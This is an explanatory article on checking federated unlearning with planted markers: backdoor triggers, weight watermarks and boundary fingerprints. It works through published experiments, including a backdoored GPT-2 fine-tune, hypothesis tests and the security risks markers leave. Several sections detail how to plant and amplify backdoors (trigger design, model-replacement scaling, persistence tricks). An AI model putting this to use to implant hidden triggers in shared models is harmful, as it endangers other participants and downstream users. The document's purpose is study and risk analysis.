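# Security Risks of Backdoors and Boundary Fingerprints Used to Verify Federated Unlearning

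## Why a participant leaving federated learning would plant a marker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, such as phones, banks or hospitals, without collecting the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central server averages into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the approach its name and its standard algorithm. Google's phone keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and hospitals have used it to predict which COVID-19 patients will need oxygen (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*).

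A participant that leaves federated learning (the leaver) may ask for federated unlearning, the removal of its data's influence from the jointly trained model. The leaver cannot easily check whether the removal happened, because a model that has unlearned its data can behave almost exactly like one that has not. Some schemes therefore let the leaver plant a marker beforehand, which can be any data, model behaviour or parameter pattern that it can track. If the marker disappears, the leaver takes this as evidence that the influence of its data has gone too.

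### One training round

At the start of a round the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns the result. The server then takes an average, weighted by how much data each participant holds:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of its training examples and $n$ is the total. When everyone holds the same amount, this comes to the same thing as adding the average change to the old model:

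$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_{t+1}^{(i)} - w_t\right)$$

The term in brackets is participant $i$'s update, and $m$ is the number of participants in the round. With ten participants, each update has a weight of one tenth. *VERIFI* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses this second form. It introduces the VeriFi framework and is the main experimental study of markers in federated unlearning.

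The server sees every update and every version of the shared model, but no training data. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each participant, including the one leaving, sees its own data, its own updates and each shared model it downloads, but not what others upload. Outside users get the finished model, or just its answers.

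Federated learning can reveal private data even when the data stays with the participant. McMahan and colleagues conceded that participants still need some trust in the server. In a simple word-count model, for example, the non-zero entries in an update reveal exactly which words a user typed. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that either the updates or the finished model is anonymous.

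### The right to erasure and the ways to unlearn

The main legal reason for unlearning is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. This is among the most frequently exercised data rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, and the organisation can refuse under five exceptions, such as the defence of legal claims. The organisation normally has one month to act, with up to two more for complex cases, according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025).

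The right belongs to individuals, so a phone owner who leaves a federation can invoke it directly. A hospital cannot invoke it in its own name, but it may have to act for a patient. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that must remove one patient's influence from the shared model after the patient revokes consent.

It is less clear how far the right applies to a trained model. The EDPB (2024) said that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, which leaves regulators to decide case by case. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting opinions on whether a person can demand complete retraining. Some legal scholars say yes, because only retraining carries a proven guarantee. The French regulator, CNIL, has said that the very high cost of retraining may justify refusing a request.

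Retraining is nevertheless the yardstick. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, define exact unlearning as producing a model $w'$ that could just as well have come from training without the deleted data:

$$w' \sim A(D \setminus D_f)$$

$A$ is the randomised training procedure, $D$ is all the data and $D_f$ is the part to forget. Approximate unlearning only aims to come close to this, in the model's parameters or in its behaviour. Both kinds of unlearning are particularly difficult in a federation because the leaver's first update changed the model from which everyone else trained in the next round, and its influence has since spread through all the later updates. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect knowledge permeation.

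Gao and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods. The costs below are for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes.

| Method | What the server does | Time (seconds) | Storage (MB) | Change in final accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Starts again from the initial model, without the leaver | 8,158 | 44 | −4.17 |
| Retraining from a breakpoint | Starts again from a saved intermediate model | 930 | 1,760 | +0.18 |
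| Calibrated subtraction | Estimates the leaver's past updates from other participants' history and subtracts them | 1,516 | 1,936 | −0.82 |
| Generated subtraction | Subtracts artificial updates from a trained generator | 186 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Individual subtraction | Subtracts the leaver's own past updates | 38 | 176 | +0.13 |
| Noise | Adds random noise to the leaver's current update | 17 | 0 | −6.26 |
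| Scaling down | Shrinks the leaver's current update and pulls the model back towards an earlier state | 22 | 44 | +0.05 |

In the subtraction methods, the server replaces the leaver's current update with $-\lambda$ times the sum of the leaver's past updates. Gao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so each round of subtraction removes about a hundredth of what those updates contributed. Their own method, Scaling, multiplies the leaver's current update by 0.1 and replaces every other participant's update with the difference between a saved earlier model and the current one. Scaling is fast and hardly affects accuracy.

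### Why the leaver cannot just test its own data

The obvious way for a departing participant to check for unlearning is to run the new model on their own records and see whether it does worse. Gao and colleagues tested this check by comparing a federation in which the participant left and the server did no unlearning with one in which the participant never left.

On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on that participant's data at the time of departure was 77.8% in the first federation and 77% in the second, a difference of 0.8 points. At the end of training, the figures were 85% and 87%. The average loss, a finer measure of error, was the same in both. On a set of face pictures, the gap at departure was 12.5 points, but in the opposite direction to the one expected, with the model doing better on the data of the participant who had left.

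High accuracy on a leaver's records is weak evidence that the model was trained on them, because a good model also does well on data it has never seen. Gao and colleagues conclude from their figures that the model still remembers the leaver's data, and that active unlearning is therefore necessary. Good performance on unseen data would explain the figures equally well. In the CIFAR-10 federation without unlearning, accuracy on the leaver's pictures rose by about seven points after the leaver had gone, and that gain must have come from training on other people's pictures.

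They then applied all seven unlearning methods and used four measures to look for a change on the leaver's data: accuracy, loss, how far the model's answers were from a uniform guess, and an estimate of each record's influence on the predictions. No measure worked for every method. Only full retraining and noise produced a clear change, and these also reduced the shared model's overall accuracy the most. Even with these two methods, then, a drop on the leaver's records need not mean that the server had removed those records in particular. Some of the other five may have removed very little. Making the participants' data less alike did not help much.

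Membership inference, an attack designed to guess whether a given record was in a model's training data, also failed to show whether the server had retrained without the leaver. The number of the leaver's records it labelled as training data was about the same after full retraining without the leaver as when the leaver had stayed, and sometimes higher. Gao and colleagues attribute this to other participants holding similar data. No two participants in their experiments shared a record, so a general resemblance was evidently enough. They used a simplified version of the attack, and a stronger one might do better.

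A leaver who takes the server's word for the deletion could be misled. According to *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a provider might falsely claim a deletion to save computing costs, keep valuable data, or avoid making the model worse. Outsiders also have no agreed procedure for checking the claim. Xue and colleagues point to a case where the same model passed one unlearning test and failed another.

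A marker shows much more clearly whether the server has acted on an unlearning request. The strongest recent example is *HermesHFL* (2026), a system for fine-tuning language models across a federation. In its tests, one participant's 200 training examples carried a secret trigger and a fixed false label. The trigger success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model gives the false label, was 90% in the round before unlearning and fell to zero in the round when unlearning took place. In a control run where the server ignored the request, the rate was 91% in that same round and later reached 100%. All five unlearning strategies brought the rate to zero or very near it, so the marker distinguished a server that acted from one that did nothing, but did little to show which strategy had worked best.

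### VeriFi's protocol

Gao and colleagues set out when the marking and checking should happen, and who does what:

1. *Notify.* The leaver tells the server that it intends to go.
2. *Mark.* It chooses or makes its markers, and trains its local copy of the model until the copy responds to them in a known way.
3. *Upload.* It sends the marked update to the server for averaging and asks for unlearning to begin. It need not reveal that there are any markers.
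4. *Unlearn.* The server applies its chosen method, over one round or several.
5. *Check.* The leaver downloads the new shared models and compares their results on the markers with those at the time of marking. A change at least as large as a threshold, $\delta$, counts as success.
6. *Leave.* The leaver goes, either satisfied or distrustful.

The experiments used seven datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, spoken commands, skin lesions, chest X-rays, and small selections of everyday objects and faces. Each federation had 100 participants with equal shares of the data, and the server chose 10 of them per round. For CIFAR-10, unlearning became available at round 40. The departing participant planted its marker at round 110, the server began unlearning at round 120, and the participant left at round 200, when training ended. Data from participants who left before round 40 was not unlearned,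 on the assumption that later training would overwrite what the model had learned from it.

A long checking period makes the departing participant more certain of the result, but it also lets them keep downloading an improving model, for 90 rounds in this case. Gao and colleagues admit this might be unfair to the other participants and suggest that the federation agree on the departure date in advance. Their main experiments assume an honest server, although distrust of the server is a major reason for wanting the test.

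The timetable has an awkward consequence for their scaling method. With ten participants in the round, the leaver among them, the published formula and settings give

$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_{40} + 0.1\,w_t + 0.01\,\Delta_a$$

where $w_{40}$ is the model saved at round 40 and $\Delta_a$ is the leaver's current update. The new model is nine-tenths the old one from round 40. That old model contains nothing of a marker from round 110, so most of the marker should vanish. But it does contain whatever the leaver contributed in the first 40 rounds, unless later training had already overwritten it. The marker could disappear here while some of the leaver's influence remained.

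### A private test in a shared model

Gao and colleagues divide VeriFi's five kinds of marker into invasive and non-invasive. Invasive markers interfere with the federated process, for instance by changing how the global model trains or by bringing in outside data. Non-invasive markers only track some of the leaver's existing samples.

In one classification, three kinds of marker are invasive. A backdoor marker is a secret trigger pattern that the model learns to associate with a chosen label. A parameter watermark is a string of bits embedded in the model's weights. A boundary fingerprint is a set of slightly altered inputs close to the boundary where the model's answer changes. The two non-invasive kinds use samples that are hard for the model to classify, but the departing participant still trains its copy of the model on them before uploading, so how non-invasive they are is debatable.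 Li and colleagues instead classify checks by whether they affect training at all, and their non-invasive group consists of membership inference, data reconstruction and cryptographic proofs.

Invasive markers are a problem for anyone running a federation because the server cannot isolate them. It averages the marked update with the rest, sends the result to the participants in the next round, and eventually releases it to outside users, some of whom may build further models on it. *HermesHFL* kept its backdoor run separate from its clean ones, which is easy in a laboratory, but a leaver in a working federation has only the one shared model to mark.

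Gao and colleagues themselves consider backdoor markers unsuitable for federated learning for this reason, and Li and colleagues warn that someone could exploit them maliciously. The risk is greatest when the test correctly shows that the server failed to unlearn, because the leaver's trigger still works. The leaver then departs in distrust, and the other 99 participants keep a model with a working backdoor whose trigger only the leaver is sure to know.

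## Planting and reading a backdoor marker

A backdoor marker uses a technique from attacks on machine learning to check whether the server has removed a departing client's contribution. The client plants a secret trigger, which should stop working once the server removes the contribution.

Gao and colleagues express this as two conditions. Write $x \oplus r$ for an input $x$ with the trigger $r$ added, $y$ for its correct label and $y_{target}$ for the chosen false one. Then

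$$f(x \oplus r) = y_{target} \ \text{ before unlearning}, \qquad \bar{f}(x \oplus r) = y \ \text{ after it,}$$

where $f$ is the marked model and $\bar{f}$ the unlearned one.

### From trigger to test

The leaver first chooses a trigger and a label. Gao and colleagues used a solid white square, 5 by 5 pixels on small pictures (32 by 32) and 25 by 25 on large ones (224 by 224), and always used class 0 as the label. In CIFAR-10 that class is aeroplanes, so a marked model classifies a picture of a dog with a white square on it as an aeroplane. A 2 by 2 square, or one that was 60% transparent, made a weaker marker.

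A trigger that someone else might also pick is a poor choice. If two participants both used the white square and class 0, the trigger would still work after the server removed one of them. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), each user picked four pixels and a label at random. For news articles, users replaced four of the last 15 words with random ones.

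Next, the leaver adds the trigger to part of its own data and changes the labels of those samples. Gao and colleagues altered 10% of the local data, or 30% for CIFAR-10. The rest stays unchanged so that the model learns to give the false label only when the trigger is present.

The leaver then fine-tunes its copy of the model on this mixture. Gao and colleagues ran 100 passes over the data for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and 50 for the other datasets, compared with one or ten in an ordinary round. On CIFAR-10 this took 264 seconds, longer than the other four kinds of marker they tested, but the final model lost only about half a point of accuracy, the smallest loss of the five.

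After uploading the marked update, the leaver downloads the new shared model and must measure the trigger success rate before unlearning begins, because a marker that works in the local copy may not survive averaging. The rate can also jump from one round to the next, so Gao and colleagues took the median over the marking round and the two rounds after it. On CIFAR-10, the median was 84.8%, and the rate was zero after full retraining.

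The choice of test inputs affects the reading. In a dataset with ten equal classes, a tenth of the pictures already belong to the target class, so a clean model seems to respond to the trigger when it classifies them correctly. *Federated Unlearning* (2022), which uses triggers to compare an unlearning method with retraining, leaves those pictures out. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) trains a model to read any digit with a 3 by 3 white patch in the corner as a 9. It applies a stricter test, counting unlearning as successful only if the model goes back to reading the correct digit. This rules out models that stop giving the false label only because unlearning damaged them.

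### Where the marker did not take

Gao and colleagues could not plant the marker on four of their seven datasets, all four of which contain large images. The shared model's success rate on the trigger was close to random guessing, so there was no marker for unlearning to remove. They conclude that the performance of invasive markers cannot be guaranteed in practice.

They attribute the failure to the high resolution, but these datasets were also small. Dividing each one among the 100 participants gives the number of altered examples that a leaver had to work with:

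| Dataset | Picture size | Examples per participant | Altered examples | Marker planted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 500 | 150 | Yes |
| Handwritten digits | 32 × 32 | 600 | 60 | Yes |
| Spoken commands (as spectrograms) | 32 × 32 | 370 | 37 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | 224 × 224 | At most 166 | At most 17 | No |
| Everyday objects | 224 × 224 | 130 | 13 | No |
| Skin lesions | 224 × 224 | 64 | 6 | No |
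| Faces | 224 × 224 | 49 | 5 | No |

The marker worked wherever the leaver had at least 37 altered examples and failed wherever it had 17 or fewer. Compared with CIFAR-10, the square also covered a smaller share of the large pictures (1.2% against 2.4%), and the leaver fine-tuned for fewer passes. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences. Resolution alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Sommer and colleagues reached 94% success on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their users had about 2,700 pictures each and altered half of them, although the model was trained centrally, not in a federation. Sommer and colleagues put the minimum for a usable marker at a few tens of examples per user.

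A hospital with a few dozen scans may therefore be unable to use this test. If it doesn't check for the marker before unlearning, it may also wrongly conclude that the server removed a marker the model never learned, since the test gives the same result in both cases.

### The variant in the weights

A parameter watermark is stored in the model's weights and needs no trigger. The leaver picks a string of bits and a secret random matrix, then trains locally with a penalty that pushes the weights of one layer towards values that encode the string. To read the watermark, the leaver multiplies the same layer of the downloaded model by the matrix and counts how many bits of the result match the string.

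Gao and colleagues embedded a 64-bit watermark in an early layer. On CIFAR-10, 46 of the bits (72%) matched before retraining and 31 (48%) matched afterwards. Random guessing would match 32 bits on average and at least 46 less than once in a thousand tries, so even this faint signal is unlikely to be chance. The watermark does not teach the model to misclassify anything, so it creates no trigger for an attacker to exploit. But it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, about three times as much as the backdoor did, and it did not detect unlearning done by adding noise. Reading it also requires access to the weights, which a participant has but an outside user often does not.

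### A test with two kinds of error

Sommer and colleagues use a standard hypothesis test to calculate how likely the leaver is to reach a wrong verdict, which a fall in the trigger success rate does not show by itself. They built their method for centralised training, where users give their data to a company that trains a model and lets them query it.

The null hypothesis is that the server deleted the data, and the alternative is that it did not. The user sends $n$ inputs with the trigger and counts the hits, meaning the inputs that get the chosen label. With $c$ or more hits, the user concludes that the server kept the data. Let $q$ be the chance of a hit if the server deleted the data and $p$ the chance if it kept them. The test can go wrong in two ways:

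$$\alpha = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate, the chance of accusing a server that did delete the data, and $\beta$ is the miss rate, the chance of clearing one that did not. The user chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, which fixes the cut-off $c$, and then calculates the miss rate.

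Suppose the trigger works 85% of the time if the server kept the data and 10% of the time if it deleted them. The leaver makes ten queries and treats five or more hits as proof that the data are still there. The false alarm rate is then about 0.16% and the miss rate about 0.14%. Lowering the cut-off to four hits cuts the miss rate to 0.013% but raises the false alarm rate to 1.3%.

The result depends heavily on how well the model learned the marker. If the trigger worked only 30% of the time before unlearning, the same ten queries and five-hit cut-off would have an 85% chance of clearing a server that had done nothing. With 100 queries and a cut-off of 20 hits, the false alarm rate would be 0.2% and the miss rate 0.9%. A company's customer must spend money or time on extra queries, but a participant in a federation has the whole model on its own machine and can run as many as its test data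 allow.

The user has to estimate both probabilities. For $p$, Sommer and colleagues advise measuring the success rate shortly before asking for deletion, since further training may have weakened the trigger. For $q$, the user can test the trigger on the model before contributing any data, or test a random trigger that nobody has planted. To be safe, the user should round $p$ down and $q$ up.

In their main experiment, 5% of users each altered half of their data. With 30 queries, both error rates were below 0.001. The miss rates below assume a false alarm rate of at most 0.001:

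| Dataset | Classes | Success rate if data kept | Success rate if data deleted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 95.6% | 11.0% | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| FEMNIST (digits grouped by writer) | 10 | 100.0% | 8.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 93.9% | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 95.6% | 26.5% | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

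Even when every user planted a trigger, the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by no more than 0.6 points.

The tiny miss rates should not be taken literally, because they use the average success rate across users and treat every query as an independent draw. A trigger may work badly for one particular user, which makes all of that user's queries less likely to succeed. When Sommer and colleagues looked at users one by one, about 4% of those on CIFAR-10 and 8% of those on the news data could not get their miss rate below 0.001. Pooling the results of three users reduced these shares to less than 0.001% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.04% on the news data. A few users' triggers worked well even though their data had never entered the training set, probably because someone else had a similar trigger with the same label. Such a user would accuse an honest server, and extra queries would make the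 accusation look stronger.

The test also distinguishes only between complete deletion and no deletion. To represent deletion, Sommer and colleagues mostly used people whose data they had left out from the start, which is equivalent to full retraining. Many federated methods remove a contribution only approximately, and Gao and colleagues found trigger responses that survived unlearning. At a success rate of 40%, the leaver in the worked example would usually reject deletion with a cut-off of four hits but accept it with a cut-off of five, so the rate is more informative than the verdict.

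The marker also may not represent the rest of the leaver's data. Gao and colleagues measured the model's performance on markers and on the leaver's ordinary records before and after retraining. The changes matched closely for every kind of marker except the backdoor.

### Dilution and amplification

In centralised training, the altered examples go into the same pool as everyone else's, and the model trains on them in every pass. In a federation, only the leaver's local copy trains on them, and the server then averages that copy with the others. If ten participants take part in a round, the leaver's update moves the shared model only a tenth of the way towards the marked version. The other nine updates come from data without the trigger and may move the weights in other directions.

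The success rate does not fall in strict proportion as participants are added, and it was 84.8% on CIFAR-10 with ten participants. But Gao and colleagues found that the change they could detect on the markers shrank as they raised the number of participants per round from 2 to 10 to 20. The effect is much stronger in a large federation. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studied a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants. An attacker who only altered training data needed to control 400 of them to make the backdoor work half the time.

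A planter can overcome dilution by amplifying its update. Let $w_t$ be the current shared model, $w^*$ the planter's marked version and $m$ the number of participants in the round, all with equal amounts of data. The planter multiplies its update by $m$ before sending it, and the average becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big[m\,(w^* - w_t) + \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_i\Big] = w^* + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_i$$

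where $\Delta_i$ is the update from participant $i$. The factor $m$ cancels the division by $m$, so the shared model becomes the planter's own model plus a small correction. Late in training the other participants have little left to change, and the correction almost disappears, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains. When participants hold different amounts of data, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the planter's own, adjusted for the server's learning rate, according to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). A clinic with 1% of the data in a round would have to multiply its update by about 100.

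Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this step model replacement, and backdoor attackers use it. With it, the attacker needed to compromise 8 of 80,000 participants instead of 400. On CIFAR-10 and word prediction, one attacker could raise the backdoor's success rate to 100% in one round.

Honest planters have adopted the same step. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) describes a scheme in which a participant plants a backdoor to prove later that it helped to build the model. The scheme uses "gradient enhancement" because a single participant otherwise has too little effect. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) also lists gradient scaling as a remedy for limited influence. Both papers concern proof of ownership, where the planter wants the backdoor to last, but a leaver in a large federation also has little influence on the model. Gao and colleagues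 relied on long fine-tuning instead, which usually also produces a larger update.

*Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that amplifying the weights by a factor of 5 or 10 raised the trigger success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. The gain is bound to be small where the backdoor already works well without amplification. The loss of accuracy makes sense because amplification enlarges everything in the update, including whatever the local copy has learned from the quirks of a small dataset. A leaver should therefore measure the success rate without amplification first. A federation that permits amplified updates lets one participant overwrite the shared model for a round.

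### Marking in advance or at departure

Participants in a federation keep their own data, so they can add the trigger at any time. They can do it from the beginning, in case they ever want to leave, or wait until they have decided to go. In the scheme of Sommer and colleagues, users hand over their data once and must mark them beforehand.

Planting the marker late keeps the trigger out of the shared model for most of the training. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timetable, the trigger is active for only ten rounds, from 110 to 120, if unlearning works. If the participant had planted it at round 10, it would have been active for up to 110 rounds. Even ten rounds expose many participants. If the server draws 10 of 100 participants at random each round, about two-thirds of the 100 will download the model at least once in that time.

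However, marking early gives better evidence. If a participant trains on its altered examples in every round, the trigger's influence spreads through its whole history, along with that of its ordinary data, so the server must deal with that history to remove the trigger. A marker planted at the last moment, as in the scaling method, can vanish when the server returns to an older model, even though that model still contains the participant's earlier contributions.

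Timing also affects how well marking works. Gao and colleagues tried marking at rounds 10, 110 and 210 and found that later marking was less successful, because a converged model is harder to change. They recommend starting when the model has roughly converged. If a marker is planted earlier, other participants' training gradually erases it. When 10 of 100 participants are drawn each round, each can refresh its marker only once in ten rounds on average.

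Amplification works best when the other updates are small, so it reverses the disadvantage of waiting to plant a marker. A participant that plants its marker at departure therefore has more reason to amplify and is more likely to succeed. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers also train their backdoors with a low learning rate so that later training does not quickly erase them. A departing participant needs its marker to last until the server acts, but a marker that lasts longer endangers people who keep using the model.

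A federation that allows backdoor markers is safer if participants plant them only when they leave. If many planted them in advance, the shared model would permanently contain working triggers, most of them belonging to participants with no plans to leave.

### A language-model example

In the backdoor test in *HermesHFL* (July 2026), ten participants fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, to sort bank customers' questions into four categories. They train only a small set of added weights. The trigger is the letters "cf" repeated 16 times at the end of a question, and the false label is category 0. One participant marks all its training examples this way from the start, and the server receives the unlearning request for round 2.

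The trigger success rates in each round were as follows:

| What the federation did | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HermesHFL's own unlearning | 93.1% | 90.4% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler version of the same method | 100% | 97.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearning, then permanent exclusion (same figures for FedOSD, a related method) | 100% | 97.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
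| Full retraining | 100% | 97.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| No deletion (control) | 100% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |

The conditions favoured a clear result. The federation was small, so there was little dilution, and the participant had altered all of its data, compared with 10% or 30% in the image experiments. A real participant that altered all of its data could not contribute anything useful.

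HermesHFL's unlearning method also suits this test. The departing participant trains the model in reverse on its own data (gradient ascent), which raises the model's error on those examples. In this test, all of those examples carried the trigger, so the procedure directly counteracted the behaviour the test measured. The participant had no ordinary examples with which to check whether the method also removed their influence.

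In the control run, the rise from 90.9% to 100% suggests that the participant kept training on its altered data after the server ignored the request. A participant that really left would stop contributing, and the trigger might then fade somewhat without any unlearning. The experiment would need another run, in which the participant leaves and the server does nothing, to show how much of the drop to zero came from unlearning.

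## Planting and reading a boundary fingerprint

To use a boundary fingerprint, the leaver trains its copy of the model to correctly classify a set of slightly altered, borderline inputs, then uploads the result. After unlearning, the leaver expects the shared model to get those inputs wrong again. Unlike a backdoor marker, a boundary fingerprint needs no trigger or false labels.

### The boundary and the inputs near it

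If every possible picture were a point on a map, with similar pictures close together, a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs would divide the map into a cat region and a dog region. The line between them is the model's decision boundary. Deep inside the dog region, the model might give "dog" a probability of 99%, while on the boundary it gives each animal 50%. With more than two classes, a point is on the boundary when the two most probable classes tie.

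An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly. The attacker takes a dog picture and nudges its pixels until the point crosses into the cat region, although a person still sees a dog. A common way to do this, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label and $L$ is the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the error, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi$ keeps the picture within a fixed distance of the original, so the change stays hard to see.

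### VeriFi's selection rule and procedure

Gao and colleagues keep only those adversarial examples for which the model can barely decide between two classes. For a picture $x$ with alteration $\sigma$, the rule is

$$\left| f_{\text{top-1}}(x+\sigma) - f_{\text{top-2}}(x+\sigma) \right| \le \gamma$$

where the two terms are the highest and second-highest class probabilities. They set $\gamma$ to 0.01. Suppose the model gives an altered dog picture 48.3% for cat and 47.6% for dog. The gap is 0.007, so the picture qualifies. A picture with 62% for cat and 30% for dog also fools the model, but its gap of 0.32 is far too large.

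The leaver then proceeds as follows:

1. *Generate.* It alters its own pictures and collects 100 that satisfy the rule.
2. *Fine-tune.* It trains its local copy on the altered pictures with their correct labels, for as many passes as with a backdoor marker. This pushes the boundary back, and the altered dog counts as a dog again.
3. *Upload.* It sends the marked update to the server, downloads the new shared model, and measures the model's accuracy on the 100 pictures.
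4. *Check.* After unlearning, it measures the accuracy again. If the server has removed the leaver's contribution, the boundary should return to roughly where it was, and the errors with it.

As with a backdoor, the leaver must confirm in step 3 that the marker survived averaging.

### From proof of ownership to proof of unlearning

Gao and colleagues adapted the method from a technique for detecting stolen models. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) treats a classifier's boundary as a fingerprint that identifies it. The owner finds 100 points near the boundary and records the label the model assigns to each. If a suspect model assigns the same labels to most of them, it is probably a copy.

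To find a point, they pick two classes $i$ and $j$ and minimise

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big)$$

where $Z$ is the model's raw score for a class and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression reaches zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$ and no other class scores higher than $i$. The number $k$ sets the distance from the boundary. If it is too small, light changes to a stolen copy alter the answers. If it is too large, unrelated models give the same answers too.

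On CIFAR-10, the share of matching answers separated copies from other models clearly:

| Suspect model | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Copies with further training | 100% |
| Copies with up to 40% of the weights removed | 100% |
| Copies with up to 7/16 of the filters removed from most layers | 71–100% |
| Same design, trained independently | 0–9% |
| Other neural network designs | 0–3% |

IPGuard reads the boundary without changing the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. VeriFi also moves the boundary, which makes it more like an older ownership scheme. In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) fine-tune a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, and later check whether a suspect model also classifies them correctly. They chose inputs near the boundary because correcting the model on inputs far from it would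 damage its performance.

Half of their inputs are "false adversaries", altered pictures that the model still classifies correctly. Training on these as well keeps the boundary from moving too far. Gao and colleagues don't describe such a safeguard, though a leaver could easily add one.

### What the fingerprint detects

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the boundary fingerprint could distinguish only two unlearning methods, full retraining and noise. They explain that the other five methods hardly change the decision boundary. They rank the fingerprint last of their five markers for verifying unlearning.

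The leaver could have detected retraining and noise without a marker, since both also clearly changed the model's results on the leaver's ordinary records. Both methods alter the whole model. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the parameters before and after unlearning was 29 for retraining and 334 for noise, compared with 3.5 for Gao and colleagues' scaling method, about 1.5 for the other four methods, and 1.4 when a participant left and the server did nothing. The fingerprint therefore seems to react to any large change in the model, so errors on it are weak evidence that the server removed this leaver's data in particular.

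Gao and colleagues also argue from theory that the fingerprint should detect scaling. They treat the model near a marker as a linear two-class classifier, $f(x) = w^{T}x + b$, in which a gap of $2/\lVert w \rVert$ separates the classes. They say scaling shrinks $w$, which widens the gap and changes the answers on the markers. But a wider gap doesn't necessarily move the boundary. Halving both $w$ and $b$, for example, widens the gap but leaves the classifier's answer to every input unchanged. Their experiments don't support the argument either, since scaling was one of the five methods the fingerprint missed.

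An honest server could also fail the test. Some federations use adversarial training, in which participants train on adversarial examples to make the model harder to fool. The shared model might then keep classifying the leaver's altered pictures correctly after a complete deletion, because the other participants' training also made it resistant to such alterations.

### The errors that the leaver takes away

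A boundary fingerprint creates a risk when unlearning succeeds, because the leaver then has up to 100 inputs that it knows the shared model gets wrong. A backdoor marker, by contrast, is most dangerous when unlearning fails.

Such inputs can be valuable to an attacker. For example, insurers use image classifiers to check doctors' diagnoses, and an altered scan could help a false claim through, according to *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024). But a fingerprint input is less flexible than a backdoor trigger, which works on any picture it is added to, because an alteration that fools the model on one picture may not work on another.

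The leaver found these weaknesses rather than creating them. They are inputs that its copy of the model could barely classify, and marking temporarily corrected the model's answers to them. Successful unlearning undoes the correction, which leaves the other participants roughly where they would have been without the marker, except that the leaver still has a list of those inputs.

Any participant who can read the model can make a much longer list. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model across 40 participants. It classified 93% of ordinary pictures correctly but none of the adversarial examples that participants computed from their own copies. An attacker can compute such examples after training, on its own machine, so the server has nothing to detect and a ban on boundary fingerprints would not prevent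 the attack.

Gao and colleagues classify boundary fingerprints as invasive, but they measured a security harm only for backdoors. Nobody appears to have tested whether a departed participant can do more damage with a boundary fingerprint than with the model alone.

### The boundary that everyone shares

Fine-tuning on the fingerprint changes the model for all participants until the server unlearns the fingerprint, and the change persists if unlearning is incomplete. Gao and colleagues found that final accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 1.5 points. They did not examine whether the change made the model easier to attack.

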